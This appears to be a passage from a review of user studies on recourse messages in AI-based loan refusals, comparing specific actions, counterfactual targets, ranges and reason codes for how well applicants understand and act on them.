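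| Share of available credit in use | Pay off the card within three months | 38 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Debt ratio | Pay off the car loan | 38 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Total card limit | Move some cards into a new loan and close them | 34 | 7 | 13 | 12 |
| Loan amount and term | Reapply for a smaller, shorter loan | 33 | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| Credit rating | Set up automatic card payments | 30 | 17 | 7 | 4 |
| Recent defaults | Make minimum payments for 24 months | 29 | 10 | 15 | 12 |
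| Number of cards and their limit | Pay off one card and close it | 25 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Income | Get a promotion, a second job or a new job | 20 | 15 | 19 | 26 |
| Recent credit enquiries | Apply for no new loans for six months | 18 | 29 | 7 | 16 |

Evan's refusal, over income, is the only one in which more people ranked the specific action last than first. The specific action still got one more first choice than the next most popular option, but only 8 people ranked it second. Its average rank was 2.11 (1 is best), compared with 1.98 for the target alone and 1.91 for the general action.

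Many participants found the advice to Evan condescending or impolite. One objected that the two directives "don't take into account Evan's personal situation". Another wrote, "Telling someone to get a better job is easier said than done." A third thought the advice unreasonable during the COVID-19 pandemic. People may be happy to read such advice on a financial website but dislike getting it from a lender that has just refused them.

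Singh and colleagues suggest treating features like income as "semi-protected", meaning that a person can change them but a writer has to raise them carefully. They compare this with guidance that doctors should avoid the word "obese".

Income may not be the only problem, though. Evan needed a 40% raise, and a message about a smaller raise might have caused less offence. Most of the features appeared in only one refusal, so the study can't separate people's feelings about a feature from their feelings about the size of the change or the researchers' wording.

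The last row of the table is harder to explain. The customer, Kajol, wanted a loan to travel, and the specific action was to avoid applying for loans for six months. Perhaps participants thought this amounted to telling her to give up the trip.

Some of the popular advice was also doubtful. Thirty-four people chose the message suggesting that Loren move her card debts into a new loan, although the lender had just refused her one. To bring her debt-to-income ratio from 52% to 33%, Julie would have to cut her yearly debt payments by $10,450, or about $870 a month, and nothing in her profile shows that her car loan costs that much.

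Preferences also varied between participants. One participant preferred the specific action in only one of the fifteen scenarios, while two others preferred it in thirteen. Another chose the general action twelve times, and another chose the target alone twelve times. People who liked the general action often valued the freedom it left. One wrote that Evan "can get creative with how to increase his income". Others found general advice too broad to be useful.

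A statistical model predicted the choices best when it included both the person's usual preference and the scenario. A lender writing to a stranger knows only the scenario, but it could ask about the applicant's usual preference and finances. Some participants also wanted to know about the customer's finances, and one would have found it easier to choose after learning how much spare income the customer had for repayments.

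### How it feels to receive the advice

Participants in that study played loan officers choosing what to send to a customer. In *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, Langer and Valera (2024) instead asked 138 people to take the customer's role and imagine that five banks had each used an AI system to refuse them a home loan.

One bank gave no reason. Two gave a bare reason, either insufficient income or an insufficient bank balance. The other two gave advice, which was that the applicant would have a higher chance next time with 10% more income or with a loan 10% smaller. Participants rated each letter from 1 to 5. The paper's regression results imply these averages:

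| Rating | No reason | Bare reason | 10% more income | 10% smaller loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to act on | 1.71 | 3.12 | 3.55 | 3.94 |
| Bank is attractive | 2.04 | 2.72 | 3.20 | 3.00 |
| Decision is fair | 2.08 | 2.97 | 3.21 | 3.37 |
| Explanation is adequate | 1.69 | 2.90 | 3.29 | 3.35 |
| Procedure is fair | 2.42 | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.18 |

Giving any reason made the biggest difference. A bare reason from the bank raised the fairness rating for the decision by 0.89, and advice raised it by only about another 0.3. Advice did better than a bare reason on every rating, but it raised the rating for the fairness of the procedure by just 0.1 more.

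People responded fairly well to the advice about income here. Unlike Evan's message, it suggested a modest increase and didn't tell people how to get it. A participant in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), a study of how people judge automated decisions, similarly approved of a lender that refused a man but told him that an extra £2,000 of income, or a smaller loan, would have been enough: "Which is the right thing to do—reject him, but give him alternatives."

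Langer and Valera expected people to welcome the suggestion of a smaller loan more than the income advice because it takes less effort. People did find it easier to act on, but it made the bank less attractive to them than the income advice did. The difference in how fair they found the decision was not statistically significant. The researchers explain the result by saying that people ask for a particular sum for a reason. Someone who needs $300,000 for a house can easily write $270,000 on the form, but then has to find the other $30,000.

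The loan officers in the earlier study seem to have been less troubled by this. When a customer wanted $20,000, 33 of 54 officers preferred to tell the customer to reapply for $8,000. It may be easier to recommend a smaller loan than to be offered one, but the two studies asked different questions, so they can't confirm this.

The ratings have other limitations. Advice tells people more about how the bank decides than a bare reason does, so they may have liked the extra information rather than the guidance itself. One of the bare reasons was mistakenly about the bank balance instead of the loan amount, so only the income letters allow a like-for-like comparison. Increasing income by 10% is also probably much harder than asking for a 10% smaller loan, so the two pieces of advice differ in difficulty as well as in subject.

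### A questionnaire for actionability

Researchers often call their methods actionable without asking the people who would have to act on them. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a questionnaire for testing such claims. The paper defines an explanation as actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision.

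They started from five existing instruments, including ones for patient leaflets, management research and online security advice. From these they drew 22 questions on eight topics. They dropped or merged questions that overlapped, and reworded the rest from the reader's point of view. Where an older instrument might ask whether a leaflet contains an action, theirs asks whether the reader can find one. This left seven statements on five topics. The last two columns below compare ratings of a specific action with ratings of a plain counterfactual:

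| Topic | Statement, shortened | Credit | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The information is clear | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Understanding | It helps me understand the reasons | Action higher | No clear difference |
| Relevance | It is relevant to my circumstances | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Relevance | It is socially appropriate | No clear difference | No clear difference |
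| Correction | It lets me correct misunderstandings about me | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Action | It lets me find at least one feasible action | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Action | It lets me break an action into steps | Action higher | Action higher |

Of the 82 people who gave ratings, 42 imagined applying for a loan and 40 imagined supervising an employee who, according to a model, was likely to resign or to stay. Each person rated a directive, a counterfactual and a prototype (a typical case from the data), and prototypes generally received the lowest ratings.

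Surprisingly, directives had no clear advantage on feasible actions, even though their purpose is to name an action. Many readers apparently worked out an action from the target. One participant assumed that an average person would already know how to improve a credit score. The directives added the steps in both settings.

The other advantage, in helping loan applicants understand the reasons, is less certain. The paper gives an effect size of 0.33, but its test statistic implies 0.23. The two figures agree for the other six credit questions, so either the effect size or the test statistic is probably wrong here. The paper also describes the language of directives as clearer, but its results show no significant difference in clarity between directives and counterfactuals.

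People rated directives and counterfactuals about equally socially appropriate. The researchers measured this partly because of the earlier complaints about condescension. Those complaints may still have been common and justified, since averaging ratings over several scenarios could hide one offensive suggestion, and with about 40 people in each setting the study could reliably detect only medium or large differences.

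A separate group of 83 people chose the "more actionable" explanation from each pair they were shown, with no definition of the term. They preferred directives to counterfactuals, and counterfactuals to prototypes, in both settings. Singh and colleagues point out that both groups were judging hypothetical cases, so the results show how actionable the advice seemed, not whether anyone could carry it out.

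### Where to name an action

Specific actions seem most welcome when they tell people something they may not know, such as that closing a particular card or clearing a particular loan would be enough. Almost everyone knows that a better job pays more, so a lender that says so tells the applicant nothing new and implies that they hadn't thought of it. This is a guess at why Evan's advice sounded condescending, but it fits the questionnaire result, in which the main thing directives added was the steps.

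People also have to find the action realistic. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that ratings of feasibility and trust best predicted how satisfied people were with an explanation. Complexity mattered less, and people could be satisfied with a fairly complex explanation if they found it believable and could act on it. A lender therefore has little reason to leave out a useful step to keep the letter short.

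For debts, card balances and missed payments, the evidence favours naming the action, provided the lender has checked that it applies to this person and would be enough. For income, the lender can give the figure needed and let the applicant decide how to reach it. The loan amount falls between these cases, because reducing it is easy on paper but a smaller sum may not serve the applicant's purpose. The lender should first ask whether it would, or offer a smaller loan as one option among others.

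In the loan example, the lender could keep its advice to pay off the car loan and add only a target for income:

> With your present debts, an income of $44,722 would also be enough.

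## Do readers understand what the message asks of them?

Readers can usually find the target in a recourse message, but many don't realise how strictly they have to meet it. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that an income of $44,722 would be enough with her present debts. She gets a raise to $44,500, decides this is close enough and applies again. Her score is about −0.02, so the lender refuses her a second time.

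### Exact values and ranges

A range makes this mistake less likely. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared ranges with exact values in an online experiment with 252 American adults. Each participant imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. The algorithm used the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the size of the loan and the time allowed to repay it.

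About half of the participants saw exact targets, such as a monthly income of $854. The others saw ranges, such as $412 to $1,013. In both groups, some people saw the targets in a table, some in a sentence and some on number lines.

The sentences came from a template that starts with the decision and then gives each new value, followed by "rather than" and the old one. Ranges use the word "between". Features that don't need to change go in brackets at the end. For the loan example, the two versions might read:

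> We refused your loan. We would have approved it with a debt ratio of 32% rather than 40% (and an income of $40,000).

> We refused your loan. We would have approved it with a debt ratio between 0% and 32% rather than 40% (and an income between $40,000 and $60,000).

Participants then answered twelve questions, four for each of three tasks, with the explanations in front of them. They could earn up to $2 extra for correct answers.

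| Task | What participants had to decide | When an applicant needs this skill |
|---|---|---|
| Spot the change | Which of two changes was more likely to lead to approval, or neither | Before she starts |
| Predict the outcome | How likely the algorithm was to approve a new application | Before she reapplies |
| Find the feature near its limit | Which feature of an approved application, if it changed slightly, was most likely to cause a refusal | While she waits for the decision |

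People given ranges got 9.24 of the twelve questions right on average, and people given exact values got 5.46. Guessing would give about 4.3, assuming that "somewhat likely" and "very likely" both counted as correct when they pointed in the right direction. People given exact values therefore scored only about one question above chance.

Their written comments help explain why. Of the 125 people with exact values, 45 said they judged an application by how close it was to the target. One wrote, "I judged whether the stats were 'close enough'". Distance is a poor guide in the loan example, because the lender would refuse a debt ratio of 33%, which is one point from the target, but approve a ratio of 10%, which is 22 points away.

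Of the 127 people given ranges, only 14 relied on distance, while 59 checked whether each value fell inside its range. In the third task, 42 looked for the feature with the least "wiggle room".

Part of the gap comes from what the messages contained, not from how well people read them. For the third task, VanNostrand and colleagues took an application that met the target and moved one value close to the end of its range. People who saw only exact values could not tell which value that was. Still, an applicant who lacks the information is no better off than one who misreads it, and people who saw ranges also did clearly better on the other two tasks.

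People given ranges also rated their own understanding higher, at 18.33 out of 25 compared with 13.49 for people given exact targets. Across both groups combined, people who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher. But ranges raised both measures, so this correlation doesn't show that someone given an exact target can tell when she has misunderstood it.

The format made no detectable difference to understanding, but people took longer to answer the questions with sentences (8.17 minutes) than with number lines (6.00 minutes). Tables took 7.02 minutes, which was not clearly different from either. The gap between sentences and number lines is about 11 seconds per question, which hardly matters to someone planning how to get a loan. The researchers deliberately kept the content and colours the same in every format, and every sentence followed the same rather dense template, so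 a well-edited letter might do better.

Many participants understood the instruction but not the reason for it. Some of the advice was to earn less and borrow more, and 69 of the 252 people said they were confused about why the algorithm favored particular values. One found the advice "illogical", and another thought the system might be preying on people with low incomes. The researchers had told participants to put their expectations aside, which a real applicant has no reason to do.

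### Which ranges a lender can guarantee

A range is safe only if the model approves every combination of values inside it, and checking one feature at a time doesn't establish that. Suppose the target is an income of $42,000 and a debt ratio of 32%, which scores 0.08. The income could fall to $40,000 if the ratio stayed at 32%, and the ratio could rise to 33.6% if the income stayed at $42,000. But if the lender put both limits in one letter, an applicant with an income of $40,000 and a ratio of 33.6% would meet them and still be rejected, with a score of −0.08.

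For the lender's simple formula, one check is enough. A higher income always raises the score and a higher ratio always lowers it, so the worst case is the lowest income with the highest ratio. That case, $40,000 and 32%, scores exactly 0, which is a pass, so every better combination passes too. The letter can therefore leave out the upper limit on income and the lower limit on the ratio, and write "$40,000 or more" and "32% or less".

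Allowing a wider range for one feature narrows the range allowed for the other. If the applicant's hours vary and her income might drop to $38,000, the ratio has to be 30.4% or less. Her debt payments could then be at most $11,552 a year, instead of the $12,800 she could pay on a steady $40,000.

Random forests, the kind of model in the experiment, need a different method. Each tree only tests whether features are above or below certain cut-offs. The decision can't change between two neighbouring cut-offs, so a program can look for a block of values in which everyone gets the same decision. But the number of blocks grows very quickly as trees are added. According to VanNostrand and colleagues, the exact form of one earlier method, RFOCSE, is too slow for forests of a reasonable size, and its faster form doesn't guarantee its ranges. Neither do two other methods, LORE and LEWIS. The team used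 its own program, FACET, which does guarantee them.

Cheon and colleagues sometimes found that a model rejects people who go too far past a target. In those cases, the letter needs to give both the lowest and highest values that qualify.

Ranges can also cause the opposite mistake. One participant wrote that an application would fail if it did not fit all the ranges, but a guaranteed range only has to contain safe combinations, and there may be others outside it. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and a ratio of 36% is outside the range in the loan example and would still score 0.2. Others counted how many ranges an application met and took that as its chance of approval, when only meeting all of them guarantees it. The lender could guard against both mistakes:

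> Under our current rules, you can get this loan if your debt ratio is 32% or less **and** your income is $40,000 or more. At your current income, that means debt payments of no more than $12,800 a year. Other combinations of debt ratio and income may also be enough.

Nobody has tested this wording. The ranges in the experiment had two ends, and a single limit may be easier still to follow.

### Reading a message and learning a rule

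A more recent experiment, *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller benefit from ranges. In it, 236 people estimated house prices with help from a model. One group saw only the model's prediction. The other groups also saw SHAP scores, an exact counterfactual or a counterfactual with ranges.

In the first 20 rounds, people saw the prediction and any explanation before estimating the true price. Only the group shown ranges did significantly better than the group with no explanation. On the paper's standardised scale, ranges reduced the average error by 0.164 and exact values by 0.123. These figures are close, and Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of explanation, although they call ranges clearly superior.

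In the next 20 rounds, people had to predict the model's output for a new house before seeing any explanation. None of the explanations made them significantly better at this.

These results are consistent with the loan experiment if reading a message and learning a model's rule are different skills. The loan participants could look at the ranges while they answered, whereas the house-price participants had to remember what they had seen and apply it to another house. A refused applicant is mostly in the same position as the loan participants, since she can keep the letter and check her own figures against it. The house-price explanations were also unusual as examples of recourse, because they described changes that would lower a house's value by €50,000.

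### "If" or "because"

A reason code in effect explains a decision with "because", while a counterfactual sentence uses "if". In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) compared these two kinds of explanation using an imaginary app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive.

The 127 participants saw 40 people's details, including their weight and how much they had drunk. They guessed the app's decision each time, then saw the right answer with one of three messages:

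| Group | Message, slightly shortened | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | If John had drunk 3 units, not 4, he would have been under the limit. | 63.6% |
| Causal | John is over the limit because he drank 4 units. | 61.4% |
| Decision only | John is over the limit. | 59.0% |

The percentages also include 40 new cases that participants judged afterwards with no feedback or explanation. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the group that saw only decisions, but the gain was about two correct answers in every 40. The causal group did not differ significantly from either group.

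People's opinions of the two kinds of explanation differed much more. They were clearly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, and trusted the app more when it gave counterfactual explanations. Causal explanations had lower average ratings than no explanation, though that difference was not significant. A lender that chose its wording by satisfaction ratings could easily overestimate how much that wording improved applicants' understanding.

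Four later experiments used a similar app and added an unfamiliar version, which presented the same cases as being about chemical safety. The explanations, such as "if she had drunk fewer units", gave a direction but no figures. In the first experiment, 177 people rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful, but predicted the app's decisions equally well after either kind. Familiarity mattered more, with people predicting correctly 66% of the time about alcohol and 56% about chemicals.

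In the second experiment, 173 people were asked to imagine that the details were their own and decide whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time their decisions matched the app's more often after counterfactual explanations, but only when those explanations had been about good results, such as being under the limit. When the explanations had been about bad results, people who had read "because" did better. In both cases, the wording that mentioned the bad result was more effective.

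A refusal is a bad result, so the experiment gives some reason to keep "because" in the letter. Its explanations contained no targets, so it couldn't test whether people would meet one and gives no reason to drop the target. The lender can use both: "We refused your loan because your debt ratio is 40%. With your present income, 32% or less would be enough."

In the last two experiments, the app was always wrong, and its explanations had cause and effect backwards. For example, an explanation might suggest that drinking less would put someone over the limit. People then matched the app's decisions 52% to 53% of the time for chemicals but only 42% to 43% for alcohol, which is worse than guessing. They seem to have relied on what they already knew about alcohol instead of what they had read. Similarly, an applicant who reads in a letter that she should earn less might assume it means she should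 earn more.

### Categories and numbers

Warren and colleagues also found that people understood categories better than numbers. The app used two categories, each with two possible values: gender (male or female) and stomach (full or empty). Its three numbers were weight, units of alcohol and time spent drinking. By the second half of the experiment, people were more accurate when they considered either category than when they considered weight or time. They had improved since the first half on both categories, but on none of the numbers.

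*User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, reports two more, with 136 and 211 people. Overall, it again finds that people understand explanations about categories more easily.

This may have more to do with the features than with how they were explained. People improved by a similar amount whichever message they received, and so did those who saw only the decisions. The researchers suggest that the reason is the number of possible values, since their cases contained 60 different drinking times and 36 different weights. It is easier to learn the effect of a full stomach than the effect of each of 36 weights.

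Warren and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to understand advice to change a credit score "from bad to good" than from 3.4 to 4.6. As recourse advice, this leaves out what the person most needs to know, which is where "good" begins. The lender could instead combine the category with its limit:

> Your debt ratio is in our "high" band. To get this loan with your current income, your ratio needs to be in the "acceptable" band, which is 32% or less.

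This range has a name, which could help the applicant remember what she is aiming for, and a figure she can use to tell when she has reached it. It would work only if the bands matched the model's threshold. If "acceptable" began at 35%, for example, she could reach it and still be refused.

### One target or several

Seeing several possible targets seems to help people understand each of them. *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (Bove, 2023) reports a laboratory study in Paris with people who knew little about AI or finance. They read about Swann, a freelance designer who wants a loan to furnish a new apartment. The model has classified the application as too risky. DiCE, the search program mentioned earlier, generated 23 target states, each differing from Swann's application in at most two features.

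One group saw a single target state. The second saw several, and the third saw several with tools for sorting, filtering and comparing them, including labels for how easy each change would be. The results cover 109 people:

| Version | Correct answers, out of 7 | Satisfaction, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One target state | 4.16 | 2.1 |
| Several | 5.14 | 2.5 |
| Several, with comparison tools | 5.0 | 2.9 |

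Readers of both versions with several target states showed significantly better understanding than readers of the version with one. All three groups had seen the example that the seven questions were about, so the difference was not simply due to having more answers on the screen. Perhaps a second example makes it clearer that each is one possible way to get approval and not a complete account of the decision. Some of the questions tested whether readers understood this.

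The comparison tools did not raise scores further. On a longer set of 14 questions, people with the tools averaged 9.66 and people without them 9.78. The published paper, *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (2023), does describe encouraging signs in people's written answers. The tools may also have made the options more satisfying to use. Only the version with them was rated significantly more satisfying than the single target, though its average rating was still below the middle of the scale.

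It is hard to test whether people understand personal advice. For example, in one question from the longer set, people were asked whether they agreed that reducing the loan amount is easier than changing jobs, and the correct answer was predetermined. That answer could be wrong for someone who needs the full amount and already has a job offer.

This supports offering two or three targets in a letter, but not all 23. The letter could offer, for example, a debt ratio of 32% with the current income or an income of $44,722 with the current debts.

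### Sequences of actions

All of these experiments used target states, not ordered lists of actions. One user study, in *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024), did use actions, but its task was quite different from recourse. The paper presents a method for explaining an AI agent's failures, such as a simulated car crashing on a highway. The method searches for a sequence similar to the agent's last few actions that would have avoided the crash. It also reruns the new sequence while varying things the agent can't control, such as how other cars behave, to see how reliably it works.

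The researchers used a highway driving task to study how these sequences affect people's ability to diagnose and correct an agent's failures, compared with explanations that suggested no actions.

Diagnosing an agent's failures is more like learning a model's rule than reading a letter, so a result in either direction would be weak evidence about recourse advice. A refused applicant has to know which of her loans to pay off and how low her debts must be before she applies again, but she doesn't have to diagnose the lender's model.

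## Does the advice help people succeed when they apply again?

Giving applicants a precise target doesn't seem to get them accepted more often than giving them a ranked list of reasons, and it can delay them when the target conflicts with something the system has no data on. Almost all the direct evidence comes from one set of three experiments.

Suppose the loan applicant fully understands her letter. If she pays off her car loan, her debt ratio will fall to 32% and the lender will approve her. But she is also due a promotion in two months that will raise her income to $45,000, which is enough for approval with her present debts. The lender has no record of the promotion, so a letter that mentions only the car loan could lead her to spend savings unnecessarily.

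### What the lender doesn't know

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe this problem in general terms. They treat reason codes and counterfactual explanations together, because both name a few features and leave out the rest. For such a message to be useful, they argue, four things have to be true:

- Changing a feature corresponds to a clear action in the real world.
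- The spread of values in the training data shows which changes are equally large.
- The advice doesn't conflict with the person's other goals.
- The model stays the same, has only two possible outcomes, and keeps favouring further movement in the same direction.

One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the same job, while a competitor's data might put the figure at $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice, and neither figure measures how hard either change would be for that person.

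The time each change takes also matters. An applicant might be able to qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the same job for another six months. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, waiting makes more sense. Someone who needs credit now and can move to a better-paid job at once might prefer advice about income. And someone who wants a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to stay in their current one because a lender's letter recommends it.

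Lenders also set the interest rate, so each target is for a loan at a particular rate. A borrower who would accept only a low-interest loan could spend months working towards a high-interest one without knowing it. Barocas and colleagues point out that the lender might choose the rate it thinks is right for the borrower or the rate that makes it the most money.

To choose the advice well, a lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting this information would invade her privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox, because they regard privacy as part of the autonomy that the explanation is supposed to give her. They accept that people can confide in lawyers without losing autonomy, but lawyers, unlike lenders, have to act in their clients' interests. One of their suggestions is to explore a similar legal duty for organisations that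 explain their decisions.

Offering several options lets the applicant use what she knows, such as her own promotion, to choose among them, but this helps only if at least one option suits her. Wachter and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a varied set of counterfactuals would often be more informative than the single closest one. Budde and colleagues note, however, that methods offering a choice don't ensure that the options avoid features a particular person can't change.

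Barocas and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that every extra option reveals more of the model. In the loan example, two exact targets give away everything. An income of $50,000 with a ratio of 40% and an income of $40,000 with a ratio of 32% both score exactly 0. Anyone who knows that the lender uses a weighted sum can draw a line through the two points and find the whole rule: the ratio must be no more than 0.8 times the income in thousands. A model with more features takes more points, but a lender worried about trade secrets or people gaming the system will still want to limit the number. (The applicant would be better off with the rule.)

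There is some evidence that people have the kind of limits this argument assumes. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), participants stopped preferring an option once it required changing one feature beyond a certain point, and they gave feasibility as the reason. But this doesn't show that a single target leads people to worse results. Barocas and colleagues called for research on what people do after reading such a message.

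### A timetable the model didn't have

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, March 2025) reports experiments designed around this argument. Participants recruited online played career counsellors helping college students whose internship applications had failed.

Each student had a résumé with zero to five stars in each of four skills. The counsellor saw the résumé, a message from the hiring manager and a timetable of courses for the next three semesters. Each course added one star to one skill, and a student could take up to four courses. The counsellor had to choose courses that would get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. To explain the hurry, the researchers described the students as struggling to pay rent and at risk of dropping out. An accepted plan earned the counsellor 5 cents if it took two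 semesters and 1 cent if it took three. A rejected plan earned nothing.

In Experiment 1, the hiring manager's message contained either a counterfactual, which gave one set of star ratings that would have led to acceptance, or reason codes, which listed three skills to improve, in order of importance.

A logistic regression model made the decisions, using only the stars. One star was worth 0.8 points in the most important skill, 0.5 in the second, 0.3 in the third and 0.2 in the fourth. The paper counts seven combinations of courses that would work. If a student can take each skill at most twice, that count fits only if the student needs more than 2.0 extra points and no more than 2.1. These are then the seven:

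| Top skill | Second skill | Third skill | Fourth skill | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 courses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.1 |

A search for the nearest accepted résumé produced the counterfactual in the first row, the only row that needs just three courses. In half of the tasks, the timetable gave a student enough room to finish, within two semesters, all the courses this advice recommended.

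In the other half, the college taught the top skill only in the second and third semesters. A student who followed the counterfactual exactly would take it in both and could reapply after three semesters. The plan in the last row takes only two semesters. The student takes the second skill in both, the top skill in the second semester, and the third skill whenever it is available. This plan requires one extra course but saves a semester. The search would not suggest it, because it requires four more stars instead of three and the model did not include the timetable.

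Of the 118 people who completed Experiment 1, 100 passed both attention checks. These are their results:

| | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Plans accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Average semesters when the timetable fitted | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Average semesters when it clashed | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Participants who preferred this message | 74% | 26% |

The difference in acceptance was not statistically significant, although Upadhyay and colleagues had expected the counterfactual to do better. Both differences in speed were significant. The averages cover only accepted plans, all of which took two or three semesters. So when the timetable clashed, about half of the successful plans based on reason codes took two semesters, compared with about one in ten based on the counterfactual.

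How much this matters depends on how often advice clashes with people's circumstances. Compared with reason codes, the counterfactual saved 0.08 semesters when it fitted those circumstances and added 0.43 when it didn't, so reason codes are faster on average if the advice clashes in more than about 16% of cases. Upadhyay and colleagues think clashes are more realistic, which seems plausible, but they set the rate themselves and nobody has measured it for real applicants.

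### How the counsellors used each message

After their last task, participants explained how they had chosen courses. The vast majority of those given a counterfactual had followed it closely. A few put time first and tried to make up for a missing course with others, usually in skills where the student was already strong. Some of them assumed that a bigger recommended increase meant a more important skill.

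Most people with reason codes started with the top skill. When it wasn't available soon enough, many took courses in all three listed skills, choosing the second skill most often (the plan in the last row of the table). Others kept taking as much of the top skill as they could. One of them admitted not focusing on how fast the student could finish. Overall, people mentioned time more often when they had reason codes.

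The ranking was unusually helpful in this task. A student who took the top skill twice could add any two other courses and still be accepted, unless both were in the fourth skill, which the message didn't list. When courses clashed in the timetable, working down the ranking led fairly naturally to the one fast plan. The counterfactual listed only the top two skills as needing improvement, so a counsellor who wanted to try the fast plan had to guess which of the other two to add.

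Oddly, the counterfactual didn't lead to a higher acceptance rate. Copying it exactly always worked, though slowly, so more than a fifth of the plans must have departed from it. Some people may have tried a faster plan that failed, and others may have misjudged which courses would produce the recommended stars.

Reason codes have a disadvantage that doesn't show in the averages. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* describes recourse as a way for people to reach their goals "non-accidentally", but a student given a ranking could choose a good plan and still not know before reapplying whether it was enough. The counterfactual told students what would be enough, but following it took an extra semester.

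### Adding weights, or a second target

The next two experiments tested whether other formats worked better than reason codes. Experiment 2 replaced the counterfactual with a bar chart of all four skills, where longer bars meant greater importance. Experiment 3 showed two counterfactuals side by side and added a timetable that fitted only one of them. The top skill was available in the first two semesters and the second skill only in the last. In each cell below, the second figure is for reason codes.

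| | Experiment 2: bar chart | Experiment 3: two counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 100 | 102 |
| Plans accepted | 81.0% / 79.2% | 88.1% / 72.3% |
| Semesters, timetable fitted | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.00 / 2.01 |
| Semesters, timetable fitted one target | not tested | 2.13 / 2.34 |
| Semesters, timetable clashed | 2.62 / 2.52 | 2.95 / 2.36 |
| Preferred | 76% / 24% | 75% / 25% |

The bar chart contained more information than the ranking but didn't significantly improve acceptance. When the timetable clashed, the chart made people slightly slower. Their comments suggest this was because a long bar made the top skill look too important to take only once. The delay was significant only among people who said they enjoy thinking hard, perhaps because they paid more attention to the bar lengths.

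With two counterfactuals, about 16 more plans in every 100 succeeded than with reason codes, and the gain in acceptance was significant with all three timetables. When the timetable fitted one of the two targets, people mostly chose that target and finished sooner than people with reason codes. This is good evidence for offering a choice, as long as one of the options suits the person.

When neither suggested option suited the timetable, people took almost the longest time possible. Some felt they had to follow one of the two. One participant concluded that the student would come close to eviction "no matter what", although a two-semester plan existed. A short list of options can easily look complete. A lender could add that other combinations may also work, but nobody has tested whether this would prompt people to look for them.

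Whether two targets are better than a ranking therefore depends on what the person has to lose. A student about to be evicted might reasonably risk a rejection to avoid losing a semester. A loan applicant with no deadline would probably prefer the safer plan, especially if a second refusal would put another credit enquiry on her record.

### Preference and performance

In all three experiments, about three quarters of participants preferred the other message to reason codes. (For the first result, the paper reports an effect size of −3.39, which is impossible on a scale from −1 to 1. Its own formula gives −0.48.) People liked the counterfactual because it was specific and gave numbers, which made choosing courses easier. Those who preferred reason codes said more about timing and freedom. One wrote, "it reads like I have more of a choice".

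The way the researchers asked the question may have widened the gap. Participants compared the two messages beside a rejected résumé with no timetable, so they couldn't see the counterfactual's main drawback. They had just learned how many of their plans had succeeded in total, but couldn't tell from that which message had helped them more. Another reason, Upadhyay and colleagues suggest, is that reason codes take more mental steps to use and people tend to dislike effort.

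A preference for a message is therefore weak evidence that it will help people get approved. This includes Singh and colleagues' finding that people like specific actions, since a specific action prescribes even more than a target does. People liked the letter that told Julie to pay off her car loan, but it could have had the same fault as the counterfactual here if she had a quicker way to qualify.

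People can also benefit from advice without rating the experience more highly. *For Better or Worse* (2023) used a game called the Alien Zoo, in which players feed a pack of aliens without knowing which plants are good for them. The pack grows or shrinks after each feeding, and players regularly see which choice would have given a better result (*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, 2022). In the 2023 study, some players saw better alternatives to their choices, some saw worse ones, some saw a mixture and some saw none. Players who saw better alternatives improved the most and those who saw none improved the least, but the groups' ratings of the experience didn't differ significantly.

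That game also compared counterfactuals with no explanation, which the internship experiments did not do because every participant received some kind of explanation. The result suggests that counterfactuals are better than nothing, at least for someone who can try again many times and has no other commitments to work around. For the internship task, random choice gives a rough baseline. If a student takes four courses and no skill more than twice, there are 19 possible combinations, and six of them lead to acceptance. Choosing one at random would succeed about 32% of the time, so acceptance rates near 80% suggest that all the messages helped a good deal.

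### How far the result carries

Upadhyay and colleagues argue that their negative result should carry over to real decisions even if their positive results don't. They call it an existence proof that a counterfactual can lead people to a worse outcome when something outside the data matters, and real life contains far more such factors than a course timetable does. This seems right as an argument against relying on a single target, but it is much weaker as an argument for reason codes, because the experiments gave reason codes several advantages they usually lack.

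Every skill in the list could be improved, more stars were always better, and the order matched the model's weights. Lenders' notices often lack these advantages, and Cheon and colleagues found that many list no feature that would be enough by itself to change the decision.

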